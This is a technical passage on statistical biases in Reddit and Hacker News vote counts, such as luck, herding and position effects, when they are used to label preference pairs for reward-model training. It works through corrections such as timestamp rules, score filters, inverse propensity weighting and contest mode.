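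Even with the exposures in the right order, a later text can win by luck. Suppose A and B are equally good, and that on average A would get 10 votes and B, with fewer viewers, would get 8. If readers vote independently, each score roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The difference *S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub> then has a mean of −2 and a variance of 10 + 8 = 18. B gets the label if the difference is at least 1. Using a normal approximation, with the usual half-vote correction for whole numbers,

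$$P(S_B > S_A) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5 + 2}{\sqrt{18}}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.59) \approx 0.28$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the rule declares B better about 28% of the time when there is nothing to choose between them. With expected scores of 40 and 20, the same formula gives 1 − Φ(20.5/√60), or about 0.4%. Much of that improvement comes from the wider gap in exposure. Expected scores of 40 and 32, which keep the original ratio, would still produce a label about 16% of the time.

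Luck is a particular problem here because the rule can label a pair in only one direction. When the later text is worse, the best possible outcome is no label, and every label that does appear is wrong. The overall error rate therefore depends on how often the later text is better and how many votes there are. As an illustration, suppose one text in each pair has a quality of 5% and the other 4%, the better one is equally likely to come first or second, and the later text has 20% fewer viewers. The Poisson calculation then gives:

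| Viewers of the earlier and later text | Method | Pairs that get a label | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 200 | Higher score wins | 93% | 32% |
| 250 and 200 | Timestamp rule | 30% | 23% |
| 2,500 and 2,000 | Higher score wins | 99% | 25% |
| 2,500 and 2,000 | Timestamp rule | 24% | under 1% |

At around 10 votes per text, the rule discards two thirds of the labels and removes only about a quarter of the error. At around 100 votes, it removes nearly all of the error. These figures are a best case because they assume that the earlier text always has more exposure and that nobody follows the displayed score.

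Herding undermines the proof in a different way, because votes per viewer no longer measure quality. Suppose 1,000 people see A and 4% upvote it, for a score of 40. B is slightly worse. 900 people see it and 3.5% would upvote it without herding, so it should end with 31 or 32. But B gets a few early upvotes, later readers see a high score, and its upvote rate rises by a third. It ends with 42 and is labeled as preferred, even though A had more viewers throughout. An increase of that size is plausible, given Hogg and Lerman's estimate that items with high displayed counts drew about twice as many votes as items with low ones.

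Herding more often helps the earlier text, which already has a score when the later one arrives. A later text that wins has therefore typically overcome herding as well as lower exposure, which makes the label safer than the proof alone suggests. But herding can also inflate the score of a late text whose first votes happen to be favorable, and the rule tends to select such texts even when they aren't better. More votes don't reliably correct this mistake, because later voters can keep following the inflated score.

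### What the rule throws away

In the running example, B is the better story, but A came first and has the higher score, 40 against 30, so the pair gets no label. That is better than a wrong label, but the dataset loses a case in which exposure hid the better text. It also loses every pair in which the earlier text won because it was better.

In one r/AskAcademia thread in SHP, an early comment with 17 points wins only one pair, against a 5-point comment posted before it. A comment with 7 points, posted about three hours later, wins six pairs. SHP has no pair matching the 17-point comment with the 7-point one, because the earlier comment has the higher score. Ranking the comments by number of wins would put the 7-point comment well ahead.

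The *j*-th of *n* texts in a thread can win at most *j* − 1 pairs and lose at most *n* − *j*, so the first text can appear only as a loser and the last only as a winner.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses 18,013 SHP pairs from r/explainlikeimfive for training, covering 17,096 responses to 3,786 prompts. With an average of 4.5 responses per prompt, there are at least 30,000 possible pairs, so at least 40% are missing, presumably because the scores were tied or the earlier response scored higher. For Stack Exchange, the same study pairs all answers to a question that have different scores. This keeps pairs in which the earlier answer scored higher, along with any advantage early answers had.

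The selection also affects what a reward model can learn. A model given only the posting times could get every SHP label right by choosing the later comment. Stanford randomises which comment it lists first, but that doesn't change which one was posted later. Reward models normally receive only the text, but the text may contain clues to when it was written. Any feature that correlates with posting late, such as length, would then also correlate with winning. This inference from the selection rule doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

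Suppose readers don't care about length, but the later of two stories is the longer one 60% of the time. The later story wins every kept pair, so the winner is also longer in about 60% of the labels, and a model trained on them would learn to score longer stories higher. The timestamp rule replaces the bias of raw vote counts towards earlier texts with an absolute bias towards later ones.

Some evidence suggests that late texts differ from early ones. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that later news comments had a higher reading age, used more varied vocabulary and stayed less close to the article's topic. Late stories on r/WritingPrompts could differ in similar ways, since their writers had more time and could read earlier responses to the prompt.

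Length is harder to attribute to the rule. Fein and colleagues found that most winning stories were longer than the losing ones before they balanced the two groups. But Spangher and colleagues label r/WritingPrompts stories by a score threshold, with no condition on timing, and their high-scoring stories were still about 1.3 times as long as the rest before balancing. Part of the pattern therefore seems to exist without the rule, perhaps because readers of the forum like longer stories. Balancing the pairs by length removes length from the comparison, whatever the cause of the difference, but leaves the other features in place.

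### Pairing texts posted close together

Another approach is to compare only texts posted at nearly the same time and let either one win. This keeps A's head start small instead of requiring B to overcome it. According to *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions* (2016), Tan and colleagues did this in 2014 with pairs of tweets that had almost the same content, came from the same author and appeared within a limited time. Few writers post two stories under one prompt, so only the time limit carries over to r/WritingPrompts.

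How much a time limit helps depends on how fast the audience shrinks. If the number of visitors to a thread halves every three hours, a text posted an hour after another misses about 21% of the audience, and one posted 15 minutes after misses about 6%. Both losses are small compared with the twofold difference in exposure between A and B in the running example.

Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, a 2020 set of models that rank replies in a conversation, was trained and validated only on pairs of Reddit replies that appeared no more than an hour apart. Reddit is so large that this limit still left 133 million pairs, counting comparisons by number of replies as well as by upvotes.

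Time-matching largely removes the selection effect described above, because early texts can win and neither text is posted late enough for its timing to make it differ much. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), which compares the similarity of human and machine stories, uses time-matching for the second reason. Its r/WritingPrompts stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so writers had little chance to change their stories after reading someone else's.

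Time-matching does less to correct for position. Jaech and colleagues tested how much bias remains after it. They took sets of 10 comments posted one after another within a short window of a Reddit discussion and tried to predict which would end with the highest score. Random guessing succeeded 17.5% of the time on average across six subreddits (more than 10% because of ties). A model that used only timing and the structure of the replies, and not the text, succeeded 24.9% of the time. In r/AskMen the figures were 18.2% and 31.4%.

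So circumstances other than the text still helped predict the winner among comments posted close together. Some of this bias comes from the reply structure, since a comment deep in a side conversation has fewer readers than a direct reply to the post. Stories on r/WritingPrompts are all direct replies, so the bias there could be smaller. But Lerman and Hogg found that the order of a list ranked by votes had nearly stopped changing after about 50 participants. A busy prompt can attract that many visitors in a few minutes, so a small head start can become a lasting advantage in position.

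A time limit also doesn't stop chance differences in votes from becoming labels, and it may even increase the number of such labels. If two equally good texts are each expected to get 10 votes, their scores will differ about 91% of the time, and under a time limit each difference becomes a label. The timestamp rule would remove half of these labels.

How much data the time limit removes depends on the forum, and for stories the loss can be severe. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* kept only 44 prompts after combining the 15-minute limit with a length of 200 to 300 words, at least 100 upvotes and a manual clean-up. The length limit and the high minimum score probably removed many of the others. Still, people take different amounts of time to write a story, and two stories are most likely to arrive within minutes of each other when the prompt is busy or the writers are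 among the fastest, so a time-matched dataset will contain a larger share of busy prompts and fast writers.

The timestamp rule can be combined with a limit on the time between the two posts, which is easy to apply using SHP's `seconds_difference` field. A limit would make the two texts more comparable, but it would also shrink the head start that justifies the label, because a shorter gap makes it less likely that the earlier text had more viewers.

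### Minimum scores and score ratios

A minimum score mainly protects against chance. The random variation in a score of 10 is about 32% of its value, and in a score of 100 it is about 10%. SHP's minimum of 2 offers little protection because it admits pairs such as 4 against 3, where a single voter decided the label. Fein and colleagues require at least 10 upvotes, which helps, but less than one might expect. If two texts have equal exposure and one is 25% better, they need about 144 and 180 votes before the expected gap reaches two standard deviations.

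Even low score thresholds discard a lot of data. Jaech and colleagues found that slightly more than half of Reddit comments had one point, meaning no votes beyond the author's own, and another 5% had less. A minimum score of 2 would remove more than half of all comments. If the removed comments were spread evenly across threads, only about a fifth of the possible pairs would remain.

Fein and colleagues give three pair counts from r/WritingPrompts that show the cost of their stricter filters. All three datasets also require a minimum difference in upvotes:

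| Timestamp rule | At least 10 upvotes | Length limits and balancing | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 1.03 million |
| No | Yes | No | 395,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 43,827 |

If earlier stories tend to score higher, the timestamp rule keeps less than half of all pairs, so more than two million pairs probably remained after the score-difference filter alone. Requiring 10 upvotes cut these to 395,000, a loss of over 80%. The timestamp rule and the length steps together then removed 89% of those.

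A minimum score also selects texts partly by their exposure. A good story under a quiet prompt may never reach 10 upvotes, while a mediocre one under a popular prompt does so easily. The surviving "rejected" stories are ones that at least a few readers liked, so the reward model's training data contains few stories that readers ignored or disliked. The filter may also raise the risk of reversed exposure, since busy prompts are most likely to draw new readers long after the first stories appear.

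Spangher and colleagues use a threshold of 10 to label stories instead of to filter them. This lets every story contribute, including early ones that the timestamp rule would allow only as losers. However, it compares stories from different prompts, so differences in audience size directly affect the labels. They test for features that predict a score for reasons unrelated to quality and correct for them, but a neglected story keeps its low label.

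A minimum ratio between the two scores addresses reversed exposure more directly. Rearranging the equation for *q*<sub>B</sub>/*q*<sub>A</sub> shows that the label is right whenever

$$\frac{N_B}{N_A} < \frac{S_B}{S_A}$$

so a required ratio of 2 protects the label unless at least twice as many people saw the later text. Fein and colleagues require a gap of at least 25% of the winner's score, which is a ratio of 4/3, so their labels can tolerate up to a third more viewers for the later story. That isn't enough for the failure described earlier, where B won by 60 to 40 and had twice as many viewers. A minimum ratio of 2 would have excluded that pair. Stanford keeps all ratios in SHP and suggests that users may prefer to train only on the larger ones.

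The minimum ratio also reduces errors from chance. For the two equally good texts that expect 10 and 8 votes, the probability of a label falls from 28% to 15% with a minimum ratio of 4/3, and to 4% with a ratio of 2. The ratio helps less against herding, which can widen a gap as well as create one. In *GuessTheKarma*, players agreed with Reddit's order much more often when the scores were very far apart, so large gaps seem to be more informative, at least for images.

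The ratio test excludes close contests. A reward model trained only on clear wins gets little training in distinguishing a good story from a slightly better one, which it needs to do when choosing between competent drafts. The test also doesn't account for the number of votes. Scores of 4 and 2 pass just as 400 and 200 do, though on Reddit the first pair represents only three net votes against one.

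A filter based on the gap in standard deviations, (*S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub>)/√(*S*<sub>A</sub> + *S*<sub>B</sub>), would account for both the gap and the number of votes. Scores of 40 and 30 give 1.2, which could easily be luck, while 400 and 300 give 3.8. But this filter accounts only for chance, so if the gap of 100 votes comes from exposure, the pair still passes comfortably, even when the lower-scoring story is better.

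## Weighting votes by the inverse of their exposure

Filters discard a pair when exposure may have determined which text scored higher. A dataset builder who can estimate exposure can keep the pair and correct the vote counts instead. For stories A and B, the correction was to divide A's 40 votes by its 1,000 readers and B's 30 votes by its 500 readers.

The general method, *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each click or vote by the text's *propensity*, which is the probability that a visitor sees the text in a given position at a given time. If one visitor in ten sees a text, each vote for it counts ten times, to make up for the nine who did not see it.

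### Clicks on search results

Joachims and colleagues developed the method for search engines that learn from clicks. They wanted to judge a new ranking using only clicks on an old one. Their measure adds up the positions that the new ranking gives to the relevant results, so a lower total is better. But the engine doesn't record which results are relevant. It records only clicks, which position bias distorts.

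Assume for now that users click on a result whenever they see it and find it relevant, and never otherwise. For each result *i*, let *y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the result is relevant and 0 if not, and let *o*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the user sees it and 0 if not. The propensity *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1. The estimate adds up the new positions of the clicked results, each divided by its propensity:

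$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{i \text{ clicked}} \frac{\text{rank}_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i} \frac{o_i \, y_i \, \text{rank}_i}{p_i}$$

The two sums are equal because *o*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a clicked result and 0 for any other. Now average over everything the user might happen to see. Only *o*<sub>i</sub> is random, and its average is *p*<sub>i</sub>, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\Delta}] = \sum_i \frac{\mathbb{E}[o_i] \, y_i \, \text{rank}_i}{p_i} = \sum_i \frac{p_i \, y_i \, \text{rank}_i}{p_i} = \sum_i y_i \, \text{rank}_i$$

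The propensities cancel and leave the true total. The proof requires the propensities to be correct and to be above zero for every relevant result. Whether a user sees one result can depend on whether they see another, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. Unclicked results drop out of the estimate, so the engine doesn't need to distinguish between results a user rejected and results they missed.

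Suppose two results are relevant. In the old ranking, everyone sees the first and a tenth of users see the second. The new ranking would put them in positions 3 and 2 respectively, so the true total is 5. Nine users in ten click only the first result, which gives an estimate of 3. The tenth user clicks both, which gives 3 + 2/0.1 = 23. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, which matches the true total. Without the weights the average would be 3.2, and a ranking algorithm trained on it would give very little weight to the position of the rarely seen result.

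Real users skip some relevant results and click on some irrelevant ones, and Joachims and colleagues also model this noise. The estimate then no longer equals the true total, but on average it still orders competing rankings correctly, because the mistaken clicks add the same expected amount to every ordering of the same results. The same algebra applies to upvotes if the quality *q*<sub>i</sub> replaces *y*<sub>i</sub>. A visitor upvotes story *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub>, and dividing by *p*<sub>i</sub> leaves *q*<sub>i</sub>.

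### The same weights for ratings

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to recommender systems. People mostly rate films they expected to like, so the recorded ratings are a skewed sample of the ratings everyone would give to everything. To measure how well a system predicts ratings, the paper divides each observed error by the probability that the user would have rated that film, then averages over all pairs of users and films.

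One test used film ratings whose missing values had been filled in artificially, so each predictor's true error was known. One predictor made all its mistakes on films that users hated, and its true average error was 0.10 stars. Another made its mistakes on films that users liked, and its true average error was 0.03 stars. Because people seldom rate films they hate, the unweighted estimates were 0.01 for the first predictor and 0.17 for the second, which made the less accurate predictor look better. The weighted estimates matched the true values.

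Weighting also helped with real data. When Schnabel and colleagues trained a system on songs that Yahoo users had chosen to rate and tested it on randomly chosen songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. To estimate the propensities for the songs, they used a small set of ratings of randomly chosen songs, which a site can get only by running an experiment.

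Votes are harder to correct than ratings. A recommender system has a record of which films each user rated, while a missing upvote can mean either that the reader saw the story and chose not to upvote it or that the reader never saw it.

### Variance, clipping and texts that nobody saw

In the search example the estimate was right on average, but it was always either 3 or 23 and never close to 5. For votes, the variance contributed by a single visitor is

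$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{\text{vote}}{p}\right) = \frac{pq(1-pq)}{p^2} = \frac{q}{p} - q^2$$

For a story with a quality of 5%, the variance of the weighted vote per visitor is 0.0475 if every visitor sees the story and about 2.5 if only 2% do. The rarely seen story needs about 53 times as many visitors for an equally precise estimate.

Uneven propensities are worse than low ones, and the propensities in a comment thread sorted by votes are very uneven. Schnabel and colleagues' bound on the estimate's likely error grows with the square root of the sum of 1/*p*². Two items with propensities of 0.5 each yield the same expected number of observations as two with 0.9 and 0.1, but the bound is about 3.6 times as wide for the uneven pair.

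Dividing by the sum of the weights of everything the users saw, instead of by the number of items, often reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a small bias. This requires a record of every view, including views that led to no vote, and public vote data has no such record.

*Clipping* requires less information. It caps the weights by replacing any propensity below a threshold τ with τ. With τ = 0.1, a vote for a text that 2% of visitors see counts 10 times instead of 50. This introduces bias, because on average the text now appears only a fifth as good as it is. With τ = 1, every weight is 1 and the result is the raw count, and lowering τ moves the result toward the full correction.

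Clipping the weights does little to improve the estimate for a single text that stays in one position, because it shrinks the estimate and its noise by the same factor. It helps when a total, such as a training loss, combines frequently and rarely seen observations, because it keeps a few chance votes at the bottom of the page from dominating. In preference labels, the bias it adds always favours the texts near the top.

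Overestimating and underestimating a propensity have unequal effects. If the true value is 0.1 and the assumed value is 0.2, the text gets half the credit it deserves. If the assumed value is 0.05, it gets double. An overestimate can at worst remove all of a text's credit, but an underestimate can inflate it without limit. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot. It's therefore safer to assume that slightly too many people reach the bottom of the list.

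Inverse weighting doesn't work for a text with a propensity of zero, because the text gets no votes and no weight can turn zero votes into information about its quality. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, point out that this is common because search engines cut off their lists and users stop scrolling. They adapt a method that the economist James Heckman devised for problems such as estimating how education affects wages when only people with jobs have wages. It first models which items reach users, based on the items' features, and then uses that model to adjust the prediction of clicks. The prediction for an unseen item therefore comes from its resemblance to other items. For stories, that would mean labelling a text by what similar texts earned, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn, so it is more honest to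 leave unseen stories out of the pairs.

A story also has a propensity of zero for everyone who left the thread before its author posted it. This causes no bias if later visitors have the same tastes as earlier ones, because their votes can then represent everyone's. If later visitors are more generous, late stories will look better than they are, even with perfect exposure figures.

### From clicks to votes

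A search engine receives many different queries, some of them only once, so Joachims and colleagues weight each click separately. A story in a thread collects all its votes under one prompt, so the calculation can be simpler.

Cut the life of the thread into intervals again, and let *V*<sub>t</sub> be the votes a story receives in interval *t* and *n*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub>*p*<sub>k(t)</sub> its exposure in that interval. There are two natural ways to estimate its quality from *T* intervals. One averages the rates, and the other divides total votes by total exposure:

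$$\hat{q}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{V_t}{n_t} \qquad\qquad \hat{q}_{\text{tot}} = \frac{\sum_t V_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

If votes follow a Poisson distribution with mean *n*<sub>t</sub>*q*, both are right on average. Their variances are

$$\text{Var}(\hat{q}_{\text{avg}}) = \frac{q}{T^2}\sum_t \frac{1}{n_t} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(\hat{q}_{\text{tot}}) = \frac{q}{\sum_t n_t}$$

The total-based estimate never has the larger variance, because (∑*n*<sub>t</sub>)(∑1/*n*<sub>t</sub>) is at least *T*² for any positive *n*<sub>t</sub> (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The two variances are equal only when every interval has the same exposure.

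Suppose 450 of story B's 500 readers come in the first hour and 50 in the second. If the story's quality is 6%, the average of the two hourly rates has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the ratio of total votes to total readers. If 26 of the 30 votes arrive in the first hour and 4 in the second, the hourly rates are 5.8% and 8%, which average to 6.9%, while the ratio of totals is 6%. The ratio of totals is also less sensitive to a bad exposure estimate. If the dataset builder assumes 25 readers in the second hour instead of 50, the average rises to 10.9% and the ratio of totals only to 6.3%.

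The ratio of total votes to total exposure counts every vote equally, so the vote history is useful mainly as a record of the story's position over time. Research on recommendations has also moved towards accounting for exposure that varies over time. Most recently, *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) aims to estimate what users would choose if every item had an equal chance of being shown.

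The simplest exposure estimate uses only a text's age. Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, assumes that each user reloads a news site at random moments, at an average rate λ. After time *t*, a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup> of users has seen the story, and its quality is its upvotes divided by that fraction and by the number of users. The number of users is the same for all stories, so it cancels in comparisons. If users reload every four hours on average, 39% of them have seen a two-hour-old story and 86% have seen an eight-hour-old one. So the older story needs 2.2 times as many upvotes to show the same quality.

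Reddit publishes every input to this formula except the reload rate. The formula assumes that a visitor sees every story on the site at each visit, so it doesn't account for position. It also assumes a steady audience, but the audience for a writing prompt fades within a day or so.

### Expected upvotes on Hacker News

Quality News, an alternative front end for Hacker News, corrects for position and traffic without view counts. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* explains the method. For several months, the developers of Quality News recorded the rank and score of every story (submitted link) once a minute, then calculated each rank's share of all votes on the site. On the front page, rank 1 receives 10.2% of the site's votes on average, rank 2 6.1%, rank 10 2.4%, and rank 40 0.4%.

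A story's *expected upvotes* in a given minute are the share for its rank times the number of votes cast on the whole site in that minute. If a story spends two minutes at rank 1 while users cast 9 votes across the site and then 5, its expected upvotes are

$$0.102 \times 9 + 0.102 \times 5 = 0.918 + 0.510 = 1.428$$

Here the site's total votes stand in for traffic, so a story's expected votes are higher in busier minutes. The *upvote rate* is the story's actual votes divided by its expected votes, both totaled over its whole life. This is the same ratio of totals as before, with exposure measured in votes instead of people. A rate of 1 means the story got as many votes as an average story would have in the same positions at the same times.

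With so few expected votes, the rate depends mostly on luck. A story that received 3 votes in those two minutes would have a rate of 2.1. Quality News therefore adds 2.3 to both the actual and the expected votes, which pulls the rate towards 1. Here the adjusted rate is 5.3/3.728, or 1.42. Once a story has dozens of expected votes, the addition hardly changes the rate.

A second correction deals with what Social Protocols call fatigue. Many people who load the front page have already seen the story at the top, and they can't vote for it twice. If *E* is the number of expected upvotes, Quality News replaces it with

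$$E_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1 - e^{-fE}}{f}, \qquad f \approx 0.0074$$

The correction lowers 10 expected upvotes to 9.6 and 100 to 71, and the adjusted figure can never exceed about 134. A story with 100 actual and 100 expected upvotes therefore gets a rate of 1.4 instead of 1. The correction converts a count of page views into a count of people, which is what exposure *N* in the score equation should measure. Threads on r/WritingPrompts probably need less correction, because few readers have a reason to reload the same prompt all day.

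Resubmitted links would make a good test of the method. Social Protocols mentions one that users submitted three times in two days. The first two submissions got a total of 6 upvotes, and the third got 437. A correction that works should give all three about the same upvote rate.

The weak point is the vote share by rank, which mixes position with appeal, as the Reddit browsing figures do. If *q̄*<sub>k</sub> is the average quality of stories at rank *k*, the share is proportional to *p*<sub>k</sub>*q̄*<sub>k</sub>, and dividing by it gives

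$$\frac{p_k \, q_i}{p_k \, \bar{q}_k} = \frac{q_i}{\bar{q}_k}$$

Dividing a story's votes by the usual count for its rank compares it with the stories that usually appear there, so a story at the top has to be better to get the same rate. Rank 1 draws 4.25 times as many votes as rank 10. If stories at rank 1 are typically 1.5 times as good, people are only 2.8 times as likely to see them. A story at rank 1 that is 1.3 times as good as one at rank 10 would then get 3.7 times as many votes. Dividing by 4.25 makes it look 13% worse, so the label marks the worse story as preferred.

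The overcorrection could be larger in a story thread. Hacker News discounts votes by age, so even the best link soon sinks and a weaker one takes its place. Reddit's "best" order doesn't discount votes by age, so a story that readers love can stay at the top for the life of the thread.

Even so, the vote share is useful as a limit. When two stories hold their positions over the same period, raw counts correct too little for the better position and vote shares correct too much, so the true ratio of exposures lies between the ratios the two methods imply. If both methods rank the same story first, that story is better, apart from chance and herding, whatever the exact viewing probabilities are. A dataset builder could keep only the pairs on which the two methods agree. To use the remaining pairs, the builder would have to separate attention from quality, for example by comparing how the same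 text does in different positions.

### Turning rates into a label

Two rates give an order, and the vote counts behind them show how far to trust it. For A and B the difference is 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points. Under Poisson voting, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{40}{1000^2} + \frac{30}{500^2}} = 0.0126$$

The difference is therefore 1.58 standard deviations. If each story was equally likely to be the better one before the votes came in, the probability that B is better is Φ(1.58), or about 94%.

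A dataset builder can round this to a plain label, drop pairs below some level of confidence, or train on the probability directly. In the last case the label is *soft*. With *w* as the weight on B, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-w)\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

It is smallest when the reward model's own probability for B equals *w*.

But 94% may be the wrong value for *w*, because it measures certainty that B is better, while the Bradley-Terry model describes how often people prefer B. If both stories had the same exposure, B would collect 6 of every 10 upvotes, which suggests a *w* of 0.6. A *w* of 0.94 trains the model towards a gap of 2.75 between the two stories' numbers, while 0.6 trains it towards a gap of 0.41. With ten times as many readers and the same rates, the certainty rises to almost 100% but B's share of the upvotes stays at 60%. Soft labels based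 on certainty would teach the model to exaggerate small differences between popular stories. A better scheme uses the share as the label and gives less weight to pairs with few votes.

All these figures treat the exposures as known, and the label depends heavily on them. A's 40 votes and B's 30 don't change in this table, only the number of people who really saw B:

| Readers who saw B | B's upvote rate | Probability that B is better |
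|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% | 94% |
| 600 | 5% | 82% |
| 750 | 4% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 12% |

The preference flips to A if the true number of readers is above 750. An estimate of 500 would then be too low by more than a third, an easy error to make when the estimate is based on a guess about how far people scroll.

The label can also account for uncertainty about exposure. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two rates is ln 1.5 = 0.41, and its standard deviation is √(1/40 + 1/30 + *s*²), where *s* is the relative error in the ratio of the two exposures. If *s* is zero, the probability that B is better is 95%, close to the earlier figure. If *s* is 30%, it falls to 85%, and more votes can't raise it above 91% unless the exposure estimate improves. The errors don't average out over many pairs either, because a wrong viewing probability for the fifth position affects every story that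 spends time there.

### When people trust the top of the list

So far, position has affected only whether people see a text. Users of search engines also click on high results because they trust the engine to put good results there. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that no set of propensities can correct for this. They write the chance of a click in position *k* as

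$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha_k \, q_i + \beta_k$$

The first term depends on the quality of the result. The second is the chance that a user would click whatever result is in that position, however poor the result.

Suppose 2,500 people open a thread. 80% of them see the top story, and 3% of those who see it vote for it on merit, which gives it 60 votes. It gets another 25 votes because it is at the top. A story further down is seen by 40% of visitors, and 4% of those vote for it on merit, which gives it 40 votes. Dividing votes by exposure ranks the worse story higher, with 85/2,000 = 4.25% for the top story and 40/1,000 = 4% for the lower one.

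A larger divisor for the top position doesn't solve the problem. To recover 3% from 85 votes, one would have to divide by 2,833. But a story with a quality of 6% would get 145 votes at the top, and recovering 6% from those takes a divisor of 2,417. The right divisor depends on the quality, which is the unknown. Vardasbi and colleagues' solution, the *affine correction*, subtracts before it divides:

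$$\hat{q}_i = \frac{\text{click} - \beta_k}{\alpha_k}$$

The average of this is (α<sub>k</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>k</sub> − β<sub>k</sub>)/α<sub>k</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub>. In the example, (85 − 25)/2,000 gives 3%, and the better story wins. An item that is shown in a trusted position but not clicked now receives a negative value, which offsets the undeserved clicks it gets at other times. If β<sub>k</sub> is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

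Herding is the closest thing to trust on Reddit, and whether it calls for the affine correction depends on how it works. If a high position or score raises every story's upvote rate by the same proportion, a propensity can account for the increase. If it adds a fixed number of votes regardless of quality, the builder has to subtract them. Herding also depends on the displayed score, which can differ between stories that have held the same position, so constants for each position capture it only roughly. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) models position and earlier votes jointly for this reason, but it requires data on both at the time of each vote.

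Dev and colleagues suggest the cruder remedy of giving later votes less weight, because they are more susceptible to herding. They add that such schemes need more research, and that people whose votes count for less may stop voting. A dataset builder who reweights votes already cast doesn't have to worry about discouraging voters, but would discount most of the votes for stories that became popular late.

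### Missing votes in pairs

Reward models and many search rankers learn from pairs. A common way to train a ranker is to pair each clicked result with each unclicked one and teach the ranker to put the clicked one higher. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) show in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* that inverse propensity weighting corrects the weight of the clicked result but still treats the unclicked one as irrelevant, even though the user may not have seen it.

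They multiply by the unclicked result's propensity as well, so the weight of a pair becomes

$$\frac{p_{\text{unclicked}}}{p_{\text{clicked}}}$$

Suppose a user clicks on a result with a propensity of 0.2. If the unclicked result is at the top, where everyone sees it, the pair has a weight of 5. If it is in a position with a propensity of 0.1, the weight is 0.5, because the missing click is weak evidence. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting would give both pairs a weight of 5. Dividing the unclicked result's propensity by the clicked result's also lowers the variance, because multiplying by a probability cannot increase a weight. Wang and colleagues still cap the ratio, and a cap of 1 worked well in their experiments.

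For upvotes, that cap turns out to be essential. The argument for the ratio assumes that people click on every relevant result they see, so a result that was seen but not clicked must be irrelevant. Readers upvote only around one story in twenty that they see, and passing over a story is a poor sign of dislike. Take the case where 1,250 people visit, 80% see A and 40% see B, and A gets 40 votes and B gets 30. Treat each vote as a pair in which the voter preferred that story to the other (few people will have upvoted both). The different weights then give:

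| Weight for each pair | Total for A | Total for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| Inverse propensity | 50 | 75 | 60% |
| Propensity ratio | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| Propensity ratio, capped at 1 | 20 | 30 | 60% |

The correct share is 60%. The uncapped ratio overshoots because it corrects for B's poor position twice, by raising the weight of B's votes and by lowering the weight of A's. The capped ratio gives the correct share because it only lowers the weight of A's votes, counting each as half a vote, as if only half of A's readers had come. No vote has a weight above 1, so a few lucky votes for a rarely seen story can't dominate training.

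Only Reddit could apply this weighting to individual votes, since the public record doesn't show who voted for what. A dataset builder can get the same effect from vote totals by scaling down the more exposed story's score to match the other story's exposure. For A and B, that means comparing 20 votes with 30.

### What a story dataset would need

Correcting the labels within a thread takes less data than the formulas suggest, because only the ratio of two stories' exposures affects their order and the absolute number of visitors cancels out. The builder needs each story's position over time, roughly how traffic varied, and the relative chance that a visitor sees each position. Checking a thread every few minutes while it is active would provide the positions, and the votes cast in the whole thread could stand in for traffic, as they do on Quality News. The viewing probabilities have to come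 from another source. Without them, the builder must choose between raw counts and vote shares by rank.

Reddit's *contest mode* would make most of this unnecessary. According to PRAW's *SubmissionModeration* page, moderators can switch it on for a single post. It puts the comments in random order by default, hides their scores from everyone except moderators, and collapses the replies to each top-level comment. These are almost exactly the conditions in the definition of quality. Random order gives every story the same average position, so there are no position weights to estimate, and voters can't follow scores they can't see.

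Posting times still matter. If visits halve every three hours, as assumed earlier, a story posted an hour after another can be corrected for its smaller audience by dividing its score by 0.79. The true loss is probably a little larger, since the first visitors had fewer stories to choose from. Contest mode also fixes the timestamp rule, because under random order a later story can't make up for the earlier one's head start by holding a better position. If the later story still scores higher, it is the better one, unless the difference is due to chance.

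The same setting makes the data hard to collect. While contest mode is on, Reddit's API reports every score as 1 to anyone who isn't a moderator. An outsider would need a moderator's help or have to record the scores just after the moderators switch the mode off and before ordinary voting resumes. aPRAW, a related Python library, lists a field that shows whether a post has contest mode enabled, so current contest threads are easy to find. Old threads are harder to find because the field presumably reverts when the mode ends.

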